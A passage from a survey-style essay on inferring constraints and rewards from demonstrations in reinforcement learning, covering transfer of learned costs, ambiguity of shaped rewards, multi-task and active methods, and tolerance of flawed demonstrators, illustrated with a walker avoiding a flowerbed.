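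For hard constraints, they prove a lemma in favour of learned costs. If an action would earn more than the expert's own in both the old environment and the new one, it must be forbidden in both, and a cost learned accurately enough will keep the agent from taking it in the new environment. The guarantee doesn't cover forbidden actions that were unattractive in the old environment. If a second flowerbed lay across route C, the walks of someone who always takes B wouldn't show that it was off limits, because C is longer than B anyway. The cost learned from those walks might not keep the agent off the second flowerbed when B floods.

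A theorem gives conditions under which a correction fails. The corrected reward must make the expert's action the best one in the old environment, with some margin over the forbidden action. The correction fails if moving to the new environment raises the forbidden action's value relative to the expert's by more than that margin, and also puts it ahead of every other action. In the suitcase example, B leads A by 1 on an ordinary day. The suitcase lowers A's total by 4 and B's by 8, so A gains 4 on B and overtakes it.

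Yue and colleagues split the change in value into three parts, which come from changes in the rewards, in the effects of actions, and in the expert's policy. The main advantage of keeping costs separate from rewards is that an action's cost doesn't depend on the rewards, so changing the rewards alone can't lower the cost of a forbidden action.

The test used four 7-by-7 grids, with three seeds each. In the original grids, the reward for reaching the goal was 1, and 5 per cent of moves were random. In the new grids, the rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10 per cent of moves were random. The corrections led to violations in the new grids, while the learned costs led to policies that had no violations and earned about as much reward as the expert.

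A reward 15 times as large is a severe test, but the correction also failed under much smaller changes. In one grid with a small budget for violations, the researchers changed only the reward at the goal. The correction remained safe at rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, but not at 1.6, 1.8 or 2, whereas the learned cost was safe at all six. On the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, they raised the rewards by only 10 per cent and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction then failed to prevent violations, while the learned cost transferred better. That result comes from three seeds on one robot, and it doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the noise.

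These tests show what happens if a designer adds an old correction, unchanged, to a new reward. Hugessen and colleagues had instead recommended treating the learned function as a cost and finding a new multiplier for each new task. Yue and colleagues' results support that advice, but they don't show that a function learned as a correction is useless as a cost.

### Learned constraints can fail too

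When the constraint is a budget, a learned cost doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within it if the effects of its actions change. Yue and colleagues give an example in which entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (ignoring the discount, which affects both equally), so the expert avoids the cell. An observer might infer a cost of 0.85, which is also over budget and so explains the expert's behaviour. In a new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The observer would now calculate the expected cost of trying it as 0.765, which is within the budget, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which is over it.

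Hard constraints depend on the demonstrator's abilities as well. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) imagine an expert driving through a forest without hitting trees. They prove that constraint inference finds a set containing the trees and every position and speed from which the expert could no longer avoid a crash. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube.

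A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position where hitting one is inevitable. A rule against hitting trees therefore has the same best policies as a rule against getting into such positions, and no amount of safe driving can distinguish the two. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a single round of constraint inference returns exactly the larger set, which contains every position where hitting a tree is inevitable.

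That set depends on the car. A car with better brakes than the demonstrator's would keep further from the trees than it needs to if it avoided the whole set. A car with worse brakes would be in danger if it treated everything outside the set as safe, because it might be unable to stop where the demonstrator still could. It would have to plan ahead using its own stopping distance. Qadri and colleagues conclude that one can't simply transfer a learned constraint between systems that move differently.

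A constraint can also be safe but useless, for example if it forbids everything the expert didn't do. Yue and colleagues therefore bound how much reward an agent could lose by using a learned cost in a new environment. The loss is small if the learned cost is nearly right and performs well with the new rewards, and if actions have similar effects in both environments. Their proof assumes that the true costs stay the same and that policies visit every permitted state with at least a minimum probability. An agent in a real environment may well avoid some permitted states, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what makes transfer hard than as a guarantee for designers.

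### When crossing is the right choice

Suppose the walker sees a child fall into a pond next to the gate. Each unit of delay now lowers the score by, say, 1,000, far more than a unit of walking ever did. With a penalty of 3, crossing the flowerbed (A) scores −2,003 and taking the path (B) scores −4,000, so an agent with the penalty runs across the flowerbed. An agent with a hard constraint still takes the path.

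Most people would run across the flowerbed. By the definitions used so far, a walker who would do so had a strong preference against trampling flowers, not a hard constraint, however consistently they kept to the path. An observer who inferred a constraint from the ten walks made the opposite mistake to the one in the suitcase case, and the child could die as a result. In both cases a large enough gain outweighs the penalty, which leads to the right action at the pond and the wrong one with the suitcase.

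But it seems odd to say that someone who breaks a rule to save a life never had a rule. Moral philosophers disagree about what a prohibition is. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals to promote. Suppose crossing the flowerbed once would let the walker shut out dogs that would otherwise trample it five times. The walker should cross if the goal is to minimize trampling, but should stay off if not trampling is a side constraint, because the constraint applies to what the walker does and not to how much trampling there is. Nozick left open whether such constraints are absolute or give way to prevent a catastrophe.

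Threshold deontology holds that a prohibition applies even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm, but lapses once enough is at stake. Critics object that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If five deaths are enough to lift the prohibition, it is hard to explain why four are not.

A walker who may cross the flowerbed whenever the gain exceeds a threshold of 50 units will make the same choice between A and B as someone with a penalty of 50. A threshold differs from a penalty when only some kinds of gain count towards it. If only danger to life counts, saving a drowning child justifies crossing, but carrying a suitcase never does, however heavy it is. One can write this as a hard constraint that depends on the state, so that the flowerbed is off limits unless somebody's life is at risk. An agent with that constraint would take B with the suitcase and A at the pond. Nobody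 was in danger on any of the ten walks, so the observer would have to learn of the exception in some other way.

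## What demonstrations leave undecided, and what more tasks or people add

Someone who would never cross the flowerbed and someone who would cross it only to save a life will both take route B, which avoids it, on ten ordinary days. Even an observer with a perfect model of how people choose can't tell them apart from those days alone, because they behave identically. (Separating what people value from their irrationality is a further problem.) Reward inference and constraint inference both leave such ambiguities, but the two need different demonstrations to resolve them.

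### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Kim and colleagues note that it is often the only reward under which an expert is exactly optimal. For example, someone who occasionally tries every option is exactly optimal only if all options are equally good.

Other rewards fit because they differ from the true one in ways that never affect a choice. Doubling every reward is one such change. Another is potential shaping, which can make a reward look completely different. It uses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and it replaces the reward r with:

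r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The gain from entering a state cancels the loss from leaving it, so over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains. (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

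Suppose a person can be indoors or in the garden, and at each step can stay put or go through the door. A step that starts in the garden is worth 1 to them, and a step that starts indoors is worth 0. With γ at 0.9, a potential of 10 for the garden and 0 for indoors gives:

| Where | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Indoors | Go out | 0 | 9 |
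| Garden | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Garden | Go in | 1 | −9 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to go out and stay out, which earns a total of 9 from indoors. But one reward describes a person who enjoys being in the garden, while the other describes a person who enjoys arriving there, hates leaving, and gets nothing from staying. Random errors don't help the observer choose between the rewards, because the odds in the Boltzmann formula depend only on the differences between totals, and shaping doesn't change those.

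The choice matters once the surroundings change. Suppose the door now jams from the inside, so anyone who tries to leave stays indoors. A robot that had learned the shaped reward for each action would expect 9 for every attempt to leave. If it started in the garden, it would go in, losing 9, and then push at the door forever, for a discounted total of 72, compared with 0 for staying in the garden. With the original reward, it would have stayed in the garden. An observer could try to attach the reward to the state the person reaches instead of the action they take, but an observer who has never seen a failed attempt has no evidence of what one is worth.

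### Constraints that lead to the same behaviour

If the observer already knows the reward, this ambiguity disappears, but another arises. Suppose the walker is exactly optimal and only length matters. Walks along B then show that A is off limits, but they give no evidence about C, which the walker had no reason to take anyway. More walks to the gate would not reduce the uncertainty about C.

Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. The hard cases are states the expert had no reason to visit, since avoiding an attractive state is itself evidence of a constraint.

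One constraint always fits, which is to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. It resembles the zero reward in fitting any demonstrations, but it has the opposite effect on a robot. With the zero reward, the robot may do anything, whereas with this constraint it may only repeat what it has seen. (CoCoRL's safe set is cautious in a similar way, but deliberately.)

Forbidding C as well as A leaves the likelihood unchanged for an exactly optimal walker but, worse, raises it for a Boltzmann-rational one. With β at 1 and only A off limits, ten walks along B have a probability of 28 per cent. Forbidding C too raises this to 100 per cent, about 3.6 times as high, even though nothing suggests that C is off limits.

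The same thing happens when the constraint is a neural network. Kim and colleagues point out that a policy trained with the usual bonus for randomness has some chance of visiting every state it can reach, so training pushes the constraint towards forbidding everything the expert did not try. Such a constraint is likely to transfer badly to a task with a different reward.

### Ruling constraints out in advance

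One remedy is to consider only a few possible constraints. If the observer knows the form of a rule and is missing only one number, very little evidence may be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, with one demonstration each. For a quadcopter, they recovered the exact size of an obstacle. For Half-Cheetah, they placed a boundary at −2.98 when the true value was −3. For the Ant robot, they got −2.05 instead of −3, an error they link to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

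Kim and colleagues had similar success with an Ant robot that had to obey either a speed limit or a straight boundary on its position. They restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of speed or position. After ten rounds of training, the average error in the limit was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position. The speed error after one round was 0.249, about the same as with their adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method, which estimates the constraint only once. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, their own method no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but the learned policies earned more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

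This works only if someone knows the form of the rule beforehand. An observer who considers only straight boundaries will infer a straight one even if the true boundary is the winding edge of a flowerbed.

Another remedy is to penalize the model for each route it forbids. Forbidding A adds 20.2 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood of the ten walks, and then forbidding C adds 1.27. With a penalty of 5 per forbidden route, the observer would forbid A and leave C open. But if C really is off limits, the observer would need about 40 walks in total before forbidding it, because each walk along B adds only 0.127 to the gain from doing so. A larger penalty prevents more permitted routes from being forbidden by mistake, but it also delays the discovery of real rules that seldom affect the demonstrator's choices.

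Scobee and Sastry instead apply their threshold to the improvement per walk, which stays at 0.127 however many walks the observer sees. With a threshold of 0.2, the observer would still treat C as open after a thousand walks without it, although a walker with β at 1 who was free to use C would have taken it about 120 times. A fixed penalty avoids this error because it is compared with the total improvement, which grows with each walk.

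*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also uses a threshold per walk, so that the same value works for datasets of any size, and calls choosing the threshold arguably the most critical step in using the method. If the threshold is too low, the method marks ground that people merely disliked as a wall. Of four values tested on a 5-by-5 grid, the highest gave the fewest false walls. But counting false walls isn't enough to choose a threshold, because one high enough to forbid nothing would produce none.

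### One rule and several errands

None of these remedies supplies evidence about C, but a different errand would. If the walker goes to sit on a bench halfway along C, that single walk shows that this part of the route is allowed, which a thousand walks to the gate could not show.

Seeing the demonstrator pursue different goals in the same place helps with constraints, while seeing them pursue the same goal in different surroundings helps with shaped rewards. For example, someone who stays in the garden when the door jams from the inside shows that they value being there, not just arriving.

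Kim and colleagues' method uses several tasks that share an environment and a constraint but have different rewards, all of which the observer knows. It extends the single-task game to K tasks:

max over c, min over policies, max over λ₁ … λ_K, of Σ [J(demonstratorᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(policyᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc)]

Each task i has its own reward rᵢ, policy and multiplier λᵢ, but all tasks share the cost c. In each round, the method finds the best policy for every task under the current cost. It then updates the cost by comparing where all the learners went with where all the experts went, considering only costs under which every expert stays within the limit. In the walker's case, learners on their way to the gate would occasionally use C, which on its own would push up the cost of C. Once the pool includes the walks to the bench, the demonstrator uses that part of C more than the learners do, so the cost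 of that part falls. The demonstrator never crosses the flowerbed on any errand, so its cost stays high.

To determine the constraint completely, the observer needs as many independent demonstrations as there are state-action pairs. A policy can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for each pair, showing how often it takes that action in that state. A limit on expected cost is a flat boundary across this space, and fixing it takes as many independent points on the boundary as there are axes, just as two points fix a line on a sheet of paper and three fix a plane in a room. An expert provides such a point only if the constraint is holding them back, so that they would get more reward without it.

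Under Kim and colleagues' lemma, the constraint is unique, apart from its scale, if there are as many optimal experts as state-action pairs. Each expert must reach the constraint's limit, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. For a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves, the lemma requires 400 experts.

The lemma is slightly too strong. An expert's action frequencies always add up to 1, so raising every cost by the same amount raises every expert's total equally, and comparing experts can't reveal the increase. For the walker, a cost of 1 for A and 0 for the other routes, with a budget of 0.1, sets the same limit as a cost of 2 for A and 1 for the others, with a budget of 1.1. Knowing the budget is enough to tell these two apart. With more than one state, potential shaping also applies to costs. If the starting state has a potential of zero, shaping leaves every policy's total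 cost unchanged, so even 400 experts in one environment could not reveal it.

Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal, because it requires knowing the cost even where no learner would want to go. They offer a weaker guarantee for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. With enough demonstrated tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that, on average over new tasks, earn at least nearly as much reward as the expert and violate the true constraint little more than the expert does. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the number needed, while halving the permitted error quadruples it. Because the guarantee is an average, a learner could still violate the constraint badly on an unusual task.

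The method was tested on a simulated Ant robot crossing a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. The ten tasks each had a different goal and two starting points. The experts knew about the walls, while the learner saw only the experts' demonstrations and the task rewards. Within one round of training, the learned policies matched the experts' reward and violations across all ten tasks, averaged over three random seeds. With further rounds, the learned constraint came to resemble the real walls.

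A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking their average or maximum didn't produce a usable map either, probably because each network forbids most of what its own expert didn't try. If only one expert needed a corridor, nine networks forbid it and one allows it. Pooling the demonstrations before training avoids this, because one expert's walk down the corridor counts as evidence that it is open to everyone.

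### Choosing the next demonstration

Randomly chosen tasks may all miss the place the learner is unsure about. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose where each demonstration starts and ends. They represent the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point.

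A demonstration is most informative where it presses against an obstacle, because it shows where the boundary lies and which way it faces. The algorithm samples several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the point on each where the model is least certain. It then looks for a start and a goal that would make the best path press against the obstacle at that point. For example, if the boundary bulges outwards, the algorithm places the start and goal on either side of the bulge. The demonstrator performs the task, and the algorithm updates the model with the result and repeats the process.

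Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The figures are the percentages of sampled points that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated vehicle and obstacle | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96 | 97.88 |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100 | 99.12 |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56 | 94.92 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass obstacle | 99.19 | 94.23 |

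On the third obstacle, choosing the tasks cut the error rate from about 5 per cent to less than half a per cent. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, since both methods classified most of the interior correctly. The benefit was smaller for a simpler vehicle and a rectangular obstacle, where accuracy was 97.62 per cent with chosen tasks and 96.92 per cent without.

These demonstrations came from an optimiser that minimised a known cost function and would perform any task on request. A person may be less willing to walk round a flowerbed from every side, and may act differently once they realise what the requests are for. The method also still assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's goal.

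### Making do without more demonstrations

An observer who cannot get more demonstrations can still learn more from the ones available. Zhang and colleagues' method varies the demonstrations in a learned simulator and treats variations with higher reward as constraint violations. Their lemma, which gives the conditions under which this is valid, considers replacing the actions in one stretch of a demonstration. The reward over the new stretch is added to the best reward still possible afterwards without breaking the constraint. By the lemma, if the demonstrator was optimal and this sum is higher than the demonstrator's, the new stretch must break the constraint somewhere.

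Including the later reward matters because a robot can earn more over a few steps by sprinting and then fall over. Zhang and colleagues estimate both the robot's movements and the later reward from the demonstrations, so the test is only approximate. It also provides evidence only about higher-reward options near the demonstrations. A longer route such as C would never count as one, so the method adds no evidence for forbidding it.

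In four simulated mazes, the researchers compared each learned map of unsafe areas with the true one. They measured overlap as the area both maps mark unsafe divided by the area either map marks unsafe, so 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method that learns from recordings and 0.38 for an adapted imitation method. The other two methods also had recordings that might contain violations.

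On five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced violations by between 35 and 97 per cent compared with the earlier method. It also earned more reward on two of them and less on the other three. These results depend on knowing the true reward, so the researchers repeated the tests with a learned one. The table gives the average number of steps in violation out of 1,000:

| Task | Earlier method | New method, true reward | New method, learned reward |
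|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-Cheetah, boundary | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker robot, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

Using the learned reward increased violations on every task, and on two of them it made the new method worse than the earlier one. This happened even though the problem was unusually easy, since the researchers trained the reward model on recorded reward values, which an observer watching a person would not have. The method relies on how the reward changes when an action changes slightly, and a model can get this wrong even if it predicts the reward values well. Also training the model to match these changes reduced violations on all five tasks, to 51.1 for Half-Cheetah, for example. This identifies the source of the errors, but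 the training still requires knowing how the true reward changes.

### Learning wants and limits together

An observer who knows neither the reward nor the constraint faces both ambiguities. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* proposes using differences between people to tell a constraint from a strong dislike. Its method, MOCI, treats limits that everyone respects as constraints and whatever varies from group to group as preferences.

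The walks aren't labelled by group, so MOCI first estimates the probability that each group produced each walk. Then it adjusts each group's reward weights, counting a walk more heavily the more likely it is to belong to that group. Finally, it forbids squares that no walk enters if doing so makes all the walks together sufficiently more likely. It repeats these steps because better weights lead to better constraints, and vice versa.

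In the simulated grid of grass, rocks and water, ten walks by people who liked grass and ten by people who liked rocks were enough for MOCI to mark the water squares as forbidden and infer which terrain each group liked. Combining the two groups reduced the problem of unvisited squares, but MOCI still marked a few ordinary squares as forbidden because neither group had happened to enter them.

The paper compares MOCI with two methods that treat all walks as coming from one kind of person. On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's constraint map had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural method. If a map marks every square as 0 or 1, this error is the share of squares it gets wrong, so 0.027 means less than one wrong square out of 25, and 0.25 means about six.

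In another of the paper's tests, separating the groups did little to help MOCI find the limits. The researchers ran MOCI on the same mixed walks but set it to assume a single group, and repeated this 50 times with new walks. The error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. MOCI found 93.5 per cent of the forbidden squares with one group and 95.5 per cent with two. Its larger advantage over the other methods therefore probably came from estimating the reward instead of taking it as given.

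Separating the groups matters more when a robot has to serve people, because a single set of weights would describe an average that fits no actual walker. A route planned with those weights might please neither people who like grass nor people who like rocks. But the designer has to choose the number of groups in advance, and a wrong choice can merge distinct tastes or split one taste in two.

### A taste everyone shares and a vow one person keeps

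MOCI's rule suits limits that bind everyone, such as a wall, and tastes that vary, such as a liking for grass. A taste that everyone shares is harder. Suppose crossing a strip of deep mud would save 2 units of walking, but some people would walk an extra 5 units to avoid the mud and others an extra 10. Everyone goes round it, including people who differ in every other respect, so an observer who treats whatever is shared as a constraint will conclude that the mud is off limits. If the way round later floods, a robot with that constraint will turn back, although any of the walkers would rather get muddy than miss an appointment.

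Watching the same people on a day when the way round is 12 units longer would correct this, because they would all cross the mud. If they still kept off the flowerbed then, the observer would have some reason to treat the mud and the flowerbed differently. Watching more people wouldn't help while each of them has only two units to gain by crossing.

The opposite problem arises if a man has vowed never to step on a flowerbed because his late wife planted it, while his neighbours cut across it every morning. The vow is a hard constraint for him, but MOCI would not infer it, because it considers forbidding only squares that nobody has entered. Kim and colleagues' method would also drop the constraint if it pooled his walks with his neighbours', because it keeps only costs under which every expert stays within the limit.

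At best, MOCI would record the man's vow as a strong dislike. If it grouped him with neighbours who otherwise share his tastes but do cross the flowerbed, it would infer a weaker dislike. A robot guiding him with a heavy suitcase might then take him across the flowerbed.

The rule fails in both cases because how many people avoid something doesn't determine how firmly each of them avoids it. To learn the vow, the observer would have to watch the man himself on many errands and see whether he goes round the flowerbed however long the detour. Kim and colleagues' method could in principle do this, since it needs different tasks but not different people. But one man makes far fewer journeys than a whole neighbourhood, so his walks would leave more of the map undecided.

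The distinction could matter a great deal in medicine. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* suggests applying MOCI to cancer treatment, where patients share limits such as safe levels of toxicity but differ in how they weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Some patients refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds even when they may die without one. Because most patients accept transfusions, the method could represent such a refusal only as a strong preference, which a large enough gain in survival would outweigh.

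## What constraint inference assumes about the demonstrator

Constraint inference treats a better option that the demonstrator passed up as evidence of a rule. This works only if the observer knows what the demonstrator was after and the demonstrator never breaks the rule. The demonstrator must also have been able to take the better option, known about it, and been good enough at the task to take it.

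An observer who is wrong about the demonstrator's goal can mistake a preference for a constraint. Suppose again that the walker takes the path, B, on ten days, and the observer thinks that only length matters to the walker. If the walker takes B to greet a neighbour, the observer will wrongly conclude that the flowerbed on the shorter route, A, is off limits.

The observer makes the same mistake, inferring a prohibition that doesn't exist, if the walker can't cross a ditch beside the flowerbed or has never noticed the way through. The same happens if the walker means to take A but keeps missing the turning for lack of skill, and so ends up on B.

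Only the assumption that the demonstrator never breaks the rule leads to the opposite error, which is missing a real rule. If the demonstrator carelessly crosses the flowerbed even once, a strict method won't forbid crossing it.

Sometimes a record contains no violations only because someone removed them. When actions have random effects, Scobee and Sastry suggest assuming that the observer sees only the demonstrations that respected the constraints. If walking along an icy edge ends in the flowerbed one time in ten, those walks are missing from the record, so the edge looks safe. They adjust the model's probabilities to match this filtered record, but warn that the adjusted probabilities don't describe how the world works, so a robot that planned with them would underestimate the risk of slipping.

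### Four reasons to avoid a flowerbed

Suppose the observer is right that the walker wants a short route and never slips up. The walker could still have several reasons for avoiding A, and they have different implications for a robot:

| Why the walker avoids A | Should a robot avoid A too? | What would reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing is forbidden | Yes | The walker stays off however long the detour |
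| The walker dislikes trampling flowers | Only while the detour costs less than the dislike | The walker crosses when B becomes long enough |
| The walker can't cross the ditch | Not if the robot can cross it | The walker crosses once there is a plank |
| The walker doesn't know about A | No | The walker crosses once someone mentions it |

The robot should adopt only prohibitions as rules. If it serves the walker, it should treat the walker's dislikes as preferences that other things can outweigh.

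More walks to the gate won't reveal which reason is correct. A rule, a ditch and ignorance all remove A from the walker's options, so the model makes the same predictions for each, and it makes almost the same predictions for a strong enough dislike. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations leaves their odds unchanged, so an observer who starts out thinking a rule is twice as likely as ignorance will still think so after a thousand walks.

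The tests in the last column all involve a change in the walker's situation, but an earlier record can also help, as the walks recorded before the obstacle appeared did for Scobee and Sastry. If the observer had seen the walker cross the flowerbed every day last month, the observer would know that the walker knew about A and could take it. A sudden switch to B would then suggest a new rule, a new ditch or a change in the walker's preferences.

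A person can also correct the robot directly. Liu and colleagues describe a growing body of work on learning from human interventions, which also suits systems that people can't operate themselves. If the walker stops the robot at the edge of the flowerbed, the walker's own inability to cross the ditch no longer explains the correction, because it applies to the robot's path. But the walker may have stopped the robot only because they thought it would fall into the ditch.

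### Prohibitions and physical limits

Scobee and Sastry define constraints to cover both prohibitions and physical limits. A constraint is any behaviour that the general model allows but that would be "infeasible or prohibited" for the actual system. In their car example, the constraints include the speed limit and the engine's top acceleration.

The definition is convenient for prediction, but the two limits carry over to different situations. The speed limit applies to every car on that road, even one with a better engine, while the engine's limit applies to that car on any road. A robot driver that learned both from demonstrations and then moved to a more powerful car should keep the speed limit and drop the engine's limit. The designer has to label which limit is which, because the demonstrations don't include that information.

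Some researchers want to learn only about physical limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a helper robot that has to carry an object with a partner whose joints or motors may be faulty. The helper first watches the partner carry the object with another robot, then takes that robot's place on a new task, where obstacles block the direct route.

Ye and colleagues point out that if a robot's partner doesn't make some movement, the movement may be impossible for it, or the task may not have required it. The robot may also compensate for its partner's weakness, so the object moves smoothly and the weakness is hidden. They treat this compensation as evidence, since a robot that keeps taking an awkward position may be doing so because its partner can't.

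The method uses a fixed list of 172 to 2,665 possible limits, depending on the setting. For each limit, it calculates how two imperfectly rational robots would respond to each other if the partner had that limit, then scores the limit by how well it predicts both robots' actions. In the more complex settings, a neural network estimates the scores. The helper then plans for the new task using only movements that the partner can probably make.

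With a single demonstration by two fixed robot arms, the inferred limits differed from the true ones by 0.031 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When the researchers used only the partner's actions, the error was 0.068. The table shows how often the helper succeeded on new tasks after eight demonstrations, all in simulation:

| Setting | Ignoring the partner's limits | Inferred limits | True limits |
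|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rod in two dimensions | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| Two fixed arms | 0% | 85% | 89% |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 26% | 63% | 70% |

Copying the demonstrations never succeeded on the new tasks.

The helper knew the goals, how the robots choose their actions and how the object moves. The true limit was always on its list of possible limits. Its conclusions were about physical limits because the simulation contained no rules for the partner to obey. If the partner had kept an elbow low because of a safety rule, the method would have inferred that the elbow was faulty.

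This work differs from ordinary constraint inference mainly in how the helper uses the result. The helper plans around the partner's limits but doesn't adopt them. In the walker's case, a guide that had learned about the ditch would lead the walker along B, but could still cross the ditch to fetch something the walker had dropped.

### Careless and clumsy demonstrators

If an observer assumes the demonstrator is skilled, it will treat each missed opportunity as a sign of a constraint, so an unskilled demonstrator can lead it to infer constraints that don't exist. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023) suppose, without having tested it, that their own method would respond to suboptimal demonstrations by finding other constraints under which those demonstrations would be optimal. An observer that assumes the demonstrator obeys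 every constraint can also miss real ones, because it takes any violation as proof that the action is allowed.

A false prohibition restricts the robot unnecessarily, while a missing one lets it do something it shouldn't. Missing prohibitions are usually more dangerous, but a robot with too many prohibitions may be unable to reach the gate at all when B floods.

More demonstrations also correct one of these errors more easily than the other. If clumsiness has led the observer to forbid A, one walk along A removes the prohibition. But if one careless crossing has led a strict observer to permit A, no number of further walks along B will restore the prohibition. A faulty position reading that puts the walker in the flowerbed can have the same effect as a real crossing, and Gaurav and colleagues give sensor noise as one reason to relax the rule.

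Making an observer more tolerant of flawed demonstrations can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. For example, Chou and colleagues' allowance for clumsy demonstrations prevents the observer from inferring some false constraints, but it also removes the evidence for some real ones.

### Allowing for occasional violations

Gaurav and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect obedience by learning a budget constraint, which only has to hold on average. They argue that this is more realistic than a hard constraint when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the probability of a violation can rarely be zero.

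The method alternates between two steps. It first finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its cost within the limit under the current cost function, and adds that policy to a collection. It then changes the cost function to make the policies in the collection as costly as possible while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, a few violations by the demonstrator don't rule out a constraint.

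Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version ends with a policy that behaves like the demonstrator's, if no other policy earns exactly the same reward. The version they run replaces a difficult step with a simpler one and loses this guarantee. They compared it with the maximum entropy method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and with an adapted imitation method. These are the mean squared errors of the learned constraints, averaged over five runs:

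| Test | Imitation method | Maximum entropy | Average-cost method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Second grid | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Balancing a pole, moving right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Balancing a pole, keeping to a region | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The new method had the smallest error in all four tests, although Gaurav and colleagues say that the maximum entropy method might have done better with more careful tuning. They also tested grids where moves sometimes slip, and found that a little noise in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint but too much made it worse.

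Because of this tolerance, the method treats the demonstrator's mistakes as permitted behavior. If the walker steps on the flowerbed by mistake one day in ten, the method has to find a cost function under which one crossing in ten is within the limit. A robot that makes full use of the limit will then cross on purpose at least one day in ten. The inference is right for a commuter whose employer accepts an occasional late arrival, but wrong for someone who forgot a rule and regrets breaking it.

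Another approach avoids inferring costs. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, let the learner pursue reward but limit how far its choices may differ from the demonstrator's. They tested this on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole, avoiding a circle and staying above a line. The demonstrations for the simplest version contained 850 steps from 40 games, and one step broke a constraint. A method that assumes the demonstrator never breaks a constraint could miss the constraint because of a step like that.

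Their agents averaged 0.09 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for the maximum entropy method and 1.99 for an agent that ignored the constraints. But the method assumes that the demonstrator performs nearly as well as possible within the constraints, so it can handle a demonstrator who is a little careless but not one who is very clumsy. It also has the learner visit forbidden places about as often as the demonstrator did, which again treats mistakes as behavior to copy.

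A model could instead treat violations as mistakes. Suppose the walker takes B nine times and A once. The walker may have a rule against crossing but forget it one day in ten, and choose on that day as if there were no rule. Or the walker may have no rule, only a dislike of the flowerbed equivalent to 4.07 units of walking. With β at 1, the probability of this sequence of walks is 1.22 per cent for the forgetful walker and 1.24 per cent for the walker with the dislike. An observer who allows for forgetting therefore can't use these ten walks to tell a rule from a moderate dislike.

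The heavy suitcase would help distinguish the two walkers, because the forgetful one would still cross about one day in ten, while the one with a dislike would cross on most days.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

The demonstrator no longer has to be skilled or obey the constraints if someone can judge the demonstrations. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Each demonstration then counts as preferred to every demonstration in a worse group, so sorting into a few groups gives many comparisons.

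A standard model of such comparisons makes the preferred demonstration likelier to win the more its reward exceeds the other's. It has no way to express that one is much better, and not merely better. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin m from the score of the preferred demonstration:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(βRᵢ − m) / [exp(βRᵢ − m) + exp(βRⱼ)]

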